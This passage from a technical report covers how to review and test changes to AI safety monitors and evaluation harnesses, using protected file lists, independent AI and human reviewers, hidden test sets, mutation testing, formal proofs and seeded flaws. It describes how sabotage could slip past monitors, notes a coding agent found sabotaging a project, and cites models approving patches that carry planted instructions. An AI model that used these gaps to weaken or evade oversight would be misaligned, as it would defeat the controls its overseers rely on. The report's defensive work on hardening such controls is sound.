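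Suppose that only 100 of those changes modify files on the protected list of safety-critical files, and that the sabotaged change is among them. Strict review of the 100 would still have a 75% chance of catching the sabotaged change but would block only about five harmless ones, so roughly one block in eight would be correct. Even two reviewers would raise only about ten false alarms. Investigating those at fifteen minutes each would take two and a half hours, compared with more than 240 hours for the 975 false alarms.

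The benefit depends on the list including the files a saboteur would use. If there is a 20% chance that the saboteur works through an unlisted file, as the XZ attacker did, the expected number of catches falls from 0.75 to 0.6. The other 9,900 changes still need AI review, but with a much higher threshold for raising an alarm.

### What AI reviews do to human reviewers

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) reports a controlled experiment on how an AI review changes a person's own review. Twenty-nine developers did 72 reviews of short Java and Python programs in which the researchers had planted problems. They did a third of the reviews alone, a third starting from a review written by ChatGPT (GPT-4), and a third starting from a review that listed every planted problem and that the researchers falsely presented as automatically generated.

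Developers found a median of 50% of the planted problems, whether they worked alone or started from ChatGPT's review. That review had already pointed out 42% of the problems on average. If people had searched as they did alone and then added ChatGPT's findings, the two together would have found about 71%, assuming their misses were independent. Instead, people mostly checked the places ChatGPT had flagged and found little elsewhere. Developers working alone commented on 484 different lines in total, compared with 371 for those who had ChatGPT's review.

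The developers kept an average of 89% of ChatGPT's findings, so their reviews were longer and contained more minor complaints, but they caught no more of the serious problems. Developers given the complete list usually reported everything on it. So people seem willing to accept correct findings, but an incomplete list discourages them from looking further. Neither kind of AI review saved a significant amount of time, because the developers still had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

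The experiment is two years old, and most of the planted problems concerned maintainability, not security. Today's AI reviewers find far more than 42%, so a person who merely follows one would probably catch more accidental bugs than a person working alone. This is less reassuring for sabotage, because a careful attacker will look for changes that the AI reviewer misses, and a person guided by its comments is least likely to find those changes.

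Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it properly. Most 2025 and 2026 work on automation bias in code review consists of developers' accounts and researchers' arguments. When Yang and colleagues warned in October 2026 against overtrusting AI reviews, this was still the controlled study they cited.

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) collected practitioners' comments in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*. Some described approving AI-written code faster because it looked professional. The researchers propose that scepticism towards such code makes reviews deeper and more effective, but slower. They also say agents' code is difficult to review because no human author formed the intent behind it, which leaves the reviewer to reconstruct the purpose of the change with nobody to ask.

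In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers reported more and larger pull requests, and some used AI reviews to decide where to focus. That is a sensible way to cope with volume, but it means deliberately narrowing their attention in the way Tufano and colleagues measured.

A label alone seems to have less effect. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked reviewers' eyes as they read human-written code, some of it labelled as AI-generated. Reviewers spent more time on the labelled code but did not scrutinise it differently. Labelling agents' pull requests is useful for record-keeping but is unlikely to make people review them much better.

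Bias can also enter before the review starts. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026), a proposal without an experiment, gives the example of an AI tool that links a pull request to the wrong issue. If the pull request's author accepts the link without checking it, later tools summarise the change wrongly and may assign reviewers with the wrong expertise. For safety tooling, a fixed rule based on the changed files should determine the reviewers.

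### Same-model review and the choice of a second model

Many coding agents can review their own work before submitting it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether ten models judged their own actions more leniently. In one test, models wrote fixes for real software issues and then rated whether the fixes were correct. The models gave some ratings in the conversation that had produced the code and others in a new one.

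The researchers measured how well the ratings separated working fixes from failed ones. A score of 1 means that the model rated every working fix above every failed one, and 0.5 is chance. GPT-5 scored 0.99 when it rated the fixes in a new conversation, 0.92 when it rated them in the next turn of the original conversation, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the code in a single response. The scores fell mainly because it gave the failed fixes higher ratings.

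A second test is closer to sabotage. The researchers planted instructions to do something insecure in code comments written to look like a maintainer's notes. They kept only the cases in which the model followed the instructions. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when it reviewed the patch as a continuation of writing it.

Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference, usually less than half a point on a ten-point scale. The model was more lenient when the code appeared in its own turns of the conversation, and letting it reason for longer did not reliably help. Starting the review in a new session largely avoids this leniency. An organisation could easily miss the problem if it tests the reviewer on code from another model or a person, because the leniency often disappears in those cases. The tasks were short and the models are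 now old, so the size of the effect may have changed, but starting a new session takes so little effort that it makes sense anyway.

The evidence that models prefer their own code because it is their own is weaker. *Style, Not Self* (2026) had models choose between two solutions without knowing who wrote them. Claude Haiku chose its own solution over DeepSeek's 75.2% of the time, while two other judges chose Haiku's about 64% of the time. No significant preference remained once the researchers standardised the surface style. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) adds that many earlier studies confused self-preference with real differences in quality, since a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better.

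A model that reviews its own code may miss the same mistake it made when writing it, even if it judges the code fairly. The usual remedy is to use a different model as the reviewer, but how much this helps depends on how different the two models are. Of the 63 flaws that GPT-6 Sol missed in SecPRBench, its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, found only four. It would have found about 35 if the two models' errors were independent.

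Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, build on a measure of such overlap called error consistency:

k = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A k of 0 means that two models agree only as often as independent models with their accuracy would, and a k of 1 means that they succeed and fail on exactly the same cases. The two OpenAI models both found or both missed 203 of the 265 flaws (76.6%). The agreement expected by chance is 53.1%, so k is about 0.5.

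Goel and colleagues refined the measure so that two different wrong answers count as disagreement. They found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, and that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, also found that errors were more correlated among accurate models, and among models with the same developer or architecture. Much of this evidence comes from models answering questions, not reviewing code.

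*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested the question more directly. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 short programs, tutorials and presentation scripts in Korean, each with five planted errors. Two Opus reviews, each in a new session, together found 42.7% of the errors, while one Opus review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 56.7%. But two GPT-5.4 reviews did almost as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. Changing the model barely helped with missing functionality, where Opus found 19% of the errors and GPT-5.4 found 21%. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper Google model, for the second review worked no better than using Opus again.

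Song's figures are uncertain because an automatic matcher decided which errors each review had found, the records for the same-model reviews could not be checked against the models' raw output, and the headline comparison used one of the more favourable pairs of runs. CRBugBench is larger and found no advantage in mixing models. When three reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol were merged into one report, it covered 68.0% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 53.6% of those they had missed. A merged report from three different models covered 66.8% and 52.8%.

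For safety tooling, the second AI reviewer should still be a strong model from another developer, working in a new session. The measured benefit is uncertain, but the extra cost is small, and an author who has learned to mislead one model would have to mislead another. Coming from a different developer doesn't make a weak model useful. Two AI approvals shouldn't count as two independent opinions, so a third check is more useful if it is of another kind, such as a person or a fixed rule.

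### Who reviews first, and who can approve

Suppose, for illustration, that an AI reviewer catches 75% of sabotaged changes and a person working alone catches 50%. If both must approve a change and their misses are independent, sabotage gets through 0.25 × 0.5 = 12.5% of the time, so together they catch 87.5%. If the person catches nothing that the AI missed, the two together catch only 75%. If either approval is enough to merge, they stop only the changes that both catch, which is 37.5% if their misses are independent.

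| Arrangement | Sabotage caught in this example | Human work |
|---|---|---|
| AI first, person reads its comments before the code | Close to 75% if the person looks only where the AI pointed | Full review |
| Person first, AI comments afterwards | 75% to 87.5% | Full review, then checking the AI's findings |
| Both blind to each other, then compared | 75% to 87.5% | The same, plus settling disagreements |
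| AI as filter, person sees only flagged changes | At most 75% | Flagged changes only |

Developers tend to like the **AI first** arrangement. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a trial at the Swedish company WirelessCar, in which developers compared AI reviews generated in advance with an assistant they could question when they wanted. They preferred the advance reviews overall, but their preference depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. The trial measured what developers preferred and did not test how well they detected problems. This order suits routine changes, where speed matters and a missed bug can be fixed later.

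Tufano and colleagues suggest having the person review the code before the AI does, so that the AI's comments don't narrow the person's search, but they didn't test this order. The AI reviewer might then follow the person's conclusions, since language models also change their verdicts when told the result of an earlier check. The system should therefore withhold the person's comments from the AI.

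**Blind review** does this in both directions. CRBugBench gives some idea of the benefit. Human reviewers had caught half of its bugs and Claude Opus 5 found 71.9%, and together they found 82.1%. Human reviewers were relatively better at catching maintainability problems, and the models did better on severe bugs and reliability. The combined figure would be different in a project whose reviewers catch more or less than half of the bugs, and it is reached only if people act on every correct finding. It is still the best evidence that people and AI reviewers complement each other when neither guides the other.

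**AI as filter** is the only practical choice for very large volumes of code. Helsing's *AI-assisted vetting of software packages* describes how the company, a European defence contractor, checks thousands of outside packages. A small model, trained on malware, scans every package, and a large language model examines those it flags. If both models flag a package, a security engineer makes the final decision. Helsing tunes the models to flag too much rather than too little and reports much shorter review times, but gives no error rates. A filter's weakness is that no person sees what it clears. Requiring two models to agree makes this worse, because a malicious package gets through if either model misses it. The review of safety tooling shouldn't depend on a filter, but a filter is useful for spotting sabotage in the rest of the code.

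Whichever reviewer goes first, the AI should be able to block a change to safety tooling but not approve one. Nobody seems to have tested this rule in an experiment. It makes sense because wrongly approving a change to a monitor may disable the monitor for months, while wrongly blocking one usually takes a few minutes of a person's time and leaves the old monitor running. An author who fools the AI reviewer also still has to get past a person. The rule fails if that person treats a change as approved because the AI didn't block it, which is another reason to have them decide before they see the AI's result.

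### A pipeline for a change to a monitor

The pipeline below applies these results to the pull request that tidies up a monitor's loading code and drops one category of dangerous actions. It combines separately tested parts with judgement, and nobody has measured it as a whole.

1. **Route the change by rule.** A simple program sees that the loading code is on the protected list and requires strict review. No model makes this decision, so no description can influence it.

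2. **Run two AI reviewers in new sessions.** They come from different developers and receive the diff, the repository and a protected document that lists what the monitor must detect. The system hides the author's description, commit messages and comments. It asks each reviewer which actions the new code would no longer detect, and stores the answers where neither the author nor the first human reviewer can see them.

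3. **Have one person review the change without the AI's findings.** This person follows the human review procedure, including the entry-by-entry comparison of the old and new lists, and records a verdict with reasons. The system then reveals the AI findings and locks the original verdict so that nobody can quietly rewrite it.

4. **Answer every AI finding.** Suppose the person concentrated on the tests and missed the dropped category, one AI reviewer reported it, and the other reported an unrelated problem with error messages. The first finding is enough to stop the merge, even though two reviewers out of three missed it. To dismiss a finding, the person has to cite the file and line that prove it wrong. Dismissing one about a weakened protection also needs a second person's agreement.

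5. **Compare the change with its description.** The author called it a tidy-up, but it narrows what the monitor detects. That may be an honest mistake, so the next step is to ask the author about it and look at their other recent changes.

6. **Have a second person check the corrected version.** This person starts from the AI findings and the first reviewer's answers. Their attention will be narrower, but the first reviewer has already searched without that guidance. If an agent wrote the change, the second approval is also needed to meet the two-person rule in the SLSA standard.

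7. **Merge only the version that everyone reviewed.** The merge program checks for two human approvals, passing tests and no unanswered AI finding. A clean AI report doesn't replace any of these. Any further edit cancels the approvals and starts new AI sessions.

The first human review might take an hour. Two strong AI reviewers produce about six findings per change, and checking them at five minutes each would take half an hour. The second human reviewer might need another half hour. A monitor that receives ten changes a week would therefore need about twenty hours of review work that week. If nobody is available to review a change, it waits until someone is.

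### Is human review still needed?

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, June 2026) argues that mandatory human review no longer makes sense for most changes. The paper presents no new experiment. Review is usually meant to find defects, enforce style, spread knowledge and keep a team aware of its code, and the paper argues that AI agents can do all of these faster and more cheaply.

Monperrus also rejects the common compromise in which agents write code and people must approve it, because people can't keep up with the volume and they approve plausible code when real scrutiny takes too much effort. The approval step then delays changes while only appearing to make them safer. Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review, and Monperrus believes that the extra defects they catch no longer justify that time.

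A rule that someone must click "approve" on every change may give very little protection, because human reviewers often miss planted flaws. In the *Coding With "Enemy"* experiment, most developers didn't notice that their AI agent was sabotaging the project.

The claim that agents can already take over code review is less well supported. Much of the evidence comes from SWE-bench, a test in which agents fix reported issues in Python projects. The best agents went from solving under 2% of the issues to more than 70% in about two years. But these agents start with a description of the problem, whereas a reviewer has to find it.

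The October benchmark papers test this claim more directly, although they were not written as replies to Monperrus. Yang and colleagues, who built CRBugBench, ask when a software factory can run "lights-off", with AI writing and reviewing code and almost no human supervision. They conclude that current evidence supports this only for narrow changes with minor consequences. For anything important, they recommend using AI reviewers alongside human ones and having an accountable person make the decision. They cite the bugs that the best AI reviewer missed and its weaker results on private company code.

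However, the trend supports Monperrus's view. In CRBugBench, Claude Opus 4.6 missed 41% of the bugs that people had caught, and Opus 5, released five months later, missed 20%. If this continues, human reviewers will soon catch few ordinary bugs in public code that AI reviewers miss.

Monperrus acknowledges that an AI reviewer may share the blind spots of the model that wrote the code, and proposes using specialised security models. To reduce missed defects in general, he suggests requiring several independent agents to agree before a merge. SecPRBench shows the limits of this approach, since eight models from five developers all missed the same 23 flaws. Requiring all eight to report no problems would also block nearly every change, because the stronger reviewers report something on most of them. Monperrus also says that no complete defence exists against text that manipulates a reviewing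 agent.

The two sides disagree less about safety tooling than the title suggests. Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes and for security-critical parts of regulated systems, and a change to an AI monitor surely counts as high-risk. The remaining question is who decides which changes need a person. Monperrus would involve people when an agent reports uncertainty or a change crosses an explicit risk threshold. An agent's uncertainty is a poor trigger for catching sabotage, because in most of the SecPRBench cases where the reviewer missed the problem, it argued for a different one in the right file. A threshold based on a protected list of files is much harder for a change's author to influence. An organisation could therefore stop requiring human approval for routine changes and keep it for changes to its monitor, as long as people maintain the list.

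## Testing the protection itself and measuring the review pipeline

Even with several reviewers, someone has to notice the missing category in the monitor's code. Running the monitor can expose the omission without anyone reading the diff. If the new version no longer flags a dangerous action that the old one flagged, a simple program can block the merge, no matter how many reviewers have approved the change.

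### Known dangerous inputs

A monitor's test inputs are records of agents' sessions, each containing an action that the monitor must flag. Some can come from real incidents, and staff can produce others by acting out dangerous behaviour in an isolated system. After every change to the monitor, an automated job runs the new version on the whole set and blocks the merge if the monitor misses any of these actions. The set also needs harmless sessions, because otherwise a monitor that flagged everything would pass. A login library needs login attempts that it must refuse, and an evaluation harness needs answers with known scores.

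People who don't write the monitor's code should keep the set of test inputs where neither the monitor's developers nor their coding agents can read it, because an author who knows the inputs can write code that recognises them. Detailed results would gradually reveal the inputs, so the author should learn only whether the change passed, while another maintainer can receive the details.

Having more examples per category makes a partial failure easier to detect. Suppose a change makes the monitor miss a tenth of the actions in one category. Five examples from that category have a 41% chance of exposing the problem, and twenty have an 88% chance. A monitor based on a language model may judge the same session differently from one run to the next, so the job should run each session several times and compare the rates.

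Such a set can't expose a weakness in a category it lacks, or code that switches the monitor off only for one account or after a certain date. If the job sends recorded sessions straight to the monitor, it also can't detect that a new tool was never connected to the monitor. Some tests should therefore imitate a dangerous action harmlessly through each tool available to the agent and check that the alert reaches a person. Running a few of these on the live system every day also distinguishes a broken monitor from a day with nothing to report.

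### Mutation testing

Mutation testing checks whether a program's tests would detect damage. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small edit, and runs the tests on every copy. If a mutant passes every test, it has survived, and a saboteur could make the same edit without failing a test.

*Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) describes how Google does this during code review. The tool swaps one operator for another, such as "less than" for "greater than", or deletes a block of statements, then shows the code's author and reviewers some of the changes that the tests didn't catch. In one example, the tests run every line of a function but never check its result, so they still pass when the line that produces the result is deleted. A coverage report would show 100% for that function because it counts the lines that tests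 run.

Mutants often survive the tests even in well-tested software. In *What It Would Take to Use Mutation Testing in Industry*, Beller, Wong and colleagues (2020) generated more than 15,000 mutants at Facebook, and over half survived. In a case study, 24 of 26 Facebook developers agreed that the mutant they were shown exposed a lack of testing.

Google's settings suit ordinary software better than safety tooling. Its developers had judged 85% of the early mutants not worth a new test, so the tool now skips code they consider uninteresting, including statements that write to a log. In a monitor, such a statement may be the alert. The tool also edits only lines that a change adds or modifies, so it has nothing to edit when a change only deletes a check. Google chose these limits partly because it has about two billion lines of code. An organisation with a short list of protected files can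 mutate all of them, including the logging statements.

The organisation can also add its own mutants, for instance by removing each category from the monitor's list in turn and confirming that a test fails each time. When a pull request edits the tests, the organisation should run the same mutants against the old and new tests. A mutant that only the old tests catch is evidence that the change weakened the tests. Mutation testing can't show that a check was never written, because there is no code to edit.

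### Comparing old and new behaviour

Another automated job can run the old and new versions on the same inputs and list every difference in their output. Nobody has to know the correct outputs, so the inputs can include thousands of ordinary sessions as well as the private set. This works especially well when the author calls the change a tidy-up, because a tidy-up shouldn't alter the output.

Programmers already check rewritten software this way. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, had Claude Opus 5.5 translate functions from the standard Python interpreter into another language, and tested each translation against the original on tens of thousands of inputs. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), Anthropic made a similar comparison with a new interpreter that Claude wrote for part of Python.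 It gave the same result as the standard interpreter on 99.95% of more than 1.7 million random programs, and the differences on the remaining programs, about 850, were known edge cases.

When a monitor is changed, someone should explain every session that the old version flagged and the new one didn't. A general label such as "edge case" isn't enough, because it could be applied to the sabotage too. Comparing the two versions misses flaws that both share and behavior that occurs only under conditions none of the inputs meets. It is also less useful when the author openly intends to change what the monitor flags, since a harmful difference can go unnoticed among the intended ones.

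### Staged release and rollback

In a staged release, the new version handles a small share of the work before it takes over the rest. If the software is a monitor, this would leave some sessions protected only by the new version, which may have been weakened. It is safer to run both versions on every session for a while and act on an alert from either.

Live use can reveal faults that prepared inputs don't trigger, such as unexpected network connections or a slowdown like the one that exposed the XZ backdoor. It may still miss sabotage that causes no obvious symptoms. If agents attempt a certain kind of dangerous action about once a month, a one-week trial has only about a one-in-five chance of including an attempt.

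Rollback, which means returning to an earlier version, shortens the time a sabotaged version runs but doesn't detect sabotage. The organisation needs to keep a trusted version ready and practise switching to it. It also needs to restrict who can switch, because an old version may lack later protections.

Restoring the original monitor doesn't recover the alerts that the weakened version failed to raise. The organisation should run the restored monitor over all the sessions from the period when the weakened version was in use, which it can do only if it stored them where the change's author couldn't alter them. After restoring an evaluation harness, it should recompute the scores and reconsider any decision that relied on the old ones.

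### Formal verification

Tests cover only the inputs that someone tries. Formal verification uses a mathematical proof that code has a stated property for every input within set limits, and a computer checks each step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that a language model can safely write such proofs even if it sometimes produces nonsense, because a small checking program rejects any invalid proof. The checker also rejects invalid proofs that a dishonest author writes on purpose.

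Writing the proofs used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The project started from the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to see whether it fails. An automatic process turned each test into a statement about all possible inputs up to a certain size, which Claude then had to prove.

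The project covered 239 of these tests, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). For each one, Claude proved that the program finishes without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check on any input under 64 megabytes. The proofs assume a model of one kind of processor running Linux. OpenNET reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines and that the work found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. The proofs don't cover problems caused by parallel threads, faulty hardware or dynamic linking, in which a program loads a library when it starts. The XZ backdoor reached the login server through a dynamically linked library.

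This is a lot of verification, but checking this property is a poor way to catch sabotage of safety tooling. A monitor that misses one category of dangerous actions doesn't crash, so it would pass. The omission is a logic error, and Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that such errors rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Anthropic tried four ways of using language models to find logic errors, and the simplest methods worked best.

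Proving that the monitor covers every category requires a stronger statement, such as "every action in a listed category produces an alert". Whoever writes that statement or the list decides what the proof protects, so a saboteur could weaken either one and still submit a valid proof.

A valid proof can also establish very little without anyone intending it. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an existing method of generating verified programs. The checker accepted 99.1% of the programs for one set of simple tasks, but 94.7% of the accepted programs did not state what the result should be, and only 1.9% had a statement that referred to the separate specification. The rest may well have been correct, but the checker's approval was no evidence of that.

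Vempaty and colleagues also describe a specification that is too weak. The program should return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the answer be zero or more, so a program can return zero for the list 5, 3, 7 and still pass. In a second method, every accepted program had to refer to its specification, but 11.5% of accepted programs on one collection of tasks and 14.8% on another still failed hidden tests. Hidden tests are therefore worth keeping even for code with a proof.

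Once code has a proof, the statement being proved needs the close review that the code would otherwise get. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, agree in *The proof is in the spec* that this statement has become the bottleneck as proofs have become easier to produce. The statement is at least much shorter than the proof. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) report in *AlphaProof Code* that Google DeepMind's agents wrote 6.5 million lines of proof about the code behind the messaging app Signal. The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which describe the processor and the required properties. The system accepts a proof only if it proves the specification that people approved. Axiom, another company that uses agents to write proofs, has a similar check to stop an agent from altering the theorem.

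Exemptions need review too, because a developer can usually tell the checker to accept a step without proof. Symbolic Software (2026), which is in a dispute with the company Cryspen, reports that a specification in Cryspen's encryption library had computed a different function from the official standard since August 2024, and that nothing exposed the mismatch with the library's code because a settings file exempted that part from checking. Specifications and exemption lists therefore belong on the protected list.

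A proof also assumes that the software beneath the program works correctly. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes fuzzing a verified compression program and finding a memory error in the supporting code of Lean, the language used for the proof.

The ordinary code around a language model is a better target for proof than the model's judgement of whether an action is dangerous, which is too loosely defined to prove correct. An organisation could try to prove that the monitor loads every listed category, that every command passes through it, and that the agent stops if the monitor returns an error.

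### Restoring fixed flaws

None of these checks measures how often the reviewers themselves miss something. For that, an organisation needs seeded flaws. Programmers have used them since the 1970s, when they borrowed the idea from an air-defence system that used it to keep its radar operators alert. A sensible procedure for safety tooling is:

1. Choose flaws that the project has already fixed, favouring those that weakened a protection. Include plenty of missing checks, which AI reviewers find much harder to spot than removed ones.
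2. Restore each flaw in an isolated copy of the software that has no route to a release, and run a test to confirm that it works again. Hide the later fix from the history and block web searches, so that reviewers can't look up the answer.
3. Add a similar number of harmless changes to measure the false-positive rate, and write all of the descriptions in the project's usual style.
4. Write the answer key before the review starts. Count a flaw as found only if the review blocks the change and names the flaw.
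5. Get permission from the organisation's leaders. Tell reviewers that tests take place, but not when, and appoint someone who can stop a test if it causes trouble.

Suppose the pipeline finds all 60 of 60 seeded flaws. Its true miss rate could still be above zero. If that rate is p, the chance of missing none of the 60 is (1 − p)^60. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

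p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

The miss rate could therefore plausibly be as high as about 5%. When there are no misses, dividing 3 by the number of flaws gives nearly the same answer.

| Seeded flaws | Missed | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 14% |
| 60 | 0 | 5% |
| 60 | 1 | 8% |
| 60 | 3 | 12% |
| 300 | 0 | 1% |

The bound applies only to flaws like those in the test. If only ten of the 60 flaws were missing checks, the upper bound on the miss rate for that type would be 26% even if the review found all ten. An organisation that worries most about missing checks should make them most of the sample.

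### Estimating how many flaws nobody found

Organisers know how many flaws they seeded. They can estimate the number of real flaws with capture-recapture, which uses the overlap between the flaws two reviewers find. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations by marking some animals and seeing how many of the marked ones they catch again. *Context Engineering* (2026) credits Eick and colleagues with applying it to software inspection.

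Suppose two people review the same code separately. One finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 12 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 12 of the first reviewer's 20 flaws, or 60%. If they also found 60% of all the flaws, their 15 imply a total of 25:

20 × 15 ÷ 12 = 25

Together the two found 20 + 15 − 12 = 23 different flaws, which leaves an estimated two unfound.

This calculation assumes that one reviewer is no more likely to find a flaw if the other has found it. Correlated misses violate that assumption and make the estimate too low. Suppose the code also contains 15 subtle flaws that neither reviewer can see. Their lists and the estimate of 25 would not change, but the true total would be 40, with 17 unfound.

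The results for two OpenAI models on SecPRBench, the collection of 265 real flaws, show how large the error can be. GPT-6 Sol found 202 flaws, GPT-5.6 Sol found 148, and both found the same 144. From these counts, capture-recapture estimates a total of about 208 flaws. The models found 206 between them, so the estimate implies that they missed about two, but they actually missed 59.

More elaborate versions of the method account for some flaws being harder to find and some reviewers being more skilled, as *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) explains. They need more data, and *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) puts the minimum for a suitable estimate at four inspectors. No version can count a kind of flaw that no reviewer can detect. The estimate can also be too high when reviewers' lists barely overlap, for example because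 one person read only the tests and the other only the main code.

For safety tooling, a high estimate is a good reason to keep looking, but reviewers shouldn't treat a low one as grounds to stop. The reviewers must not see each other's findings before finishing their own lists, and someone must remove false alarms from both lists before counting.

### What to record and when to repeat the measurement

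Seeded flaws from a project's history are probably easier to find than real sabotage, because someone has already found every one of them. To make the test harder, an organisation can ask a trusted person outside the review team to design some new flaws for the isolated copy, and can report those results separately.

Reviewers may also recognise the test, and people who suspect one may become as alert as the developers whom Braz and colleagues told to look for security issues. An AI reviewer may recognise a public fix from its training data or detect that the repository is a copy. After each round, the organisers should ask the human reviewers which changes they thought were planted, and search the AI reviewers' reasoning for similar guesses. If those guesses are better than chance, the measured recall is probably higher than it would be in ordinary review.

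For each seeded flaw, the organisers should record its type, which reviewers blocked the change, which named the flaw, and whether they did so before seeing anyone else's findings. They should also record how long each review took and the exact version of every AI reviewer's model, instructions and tools. For harmless changes, they should record the false alarms and how long people spent clearing them. Authors and coding agents must not have access to these records, because a list of missed flaws would show them what gets through review.

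Measuring the AI reviewer is cheap enough to repeat whenever the model, its instructions or its tools change. Claude Opus 5 cost $2.97 per change in CRBugBench, so reviewing 60 flawed and 60 harmless changes would cost about $360 at that rate. Human reviewers could receive five seeded flaws a month, or 60 a year, mixed in with their normal work. At about two hours of human work per change, the flawed changes would take ten hours a month, and the harmless changes would take additional time.

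The organisation should also measure the review pipeline again when it brings in a new group of reviewers or makes a major redesign of the safety tooling. When review misses a seeded flaw, the organisation should add to its private test set an input that would have exposed the flaw, then fix the weakness in the review. The next round needs new flaws, because the ones used to find that weakness can't fairly measure the improved pipeline.
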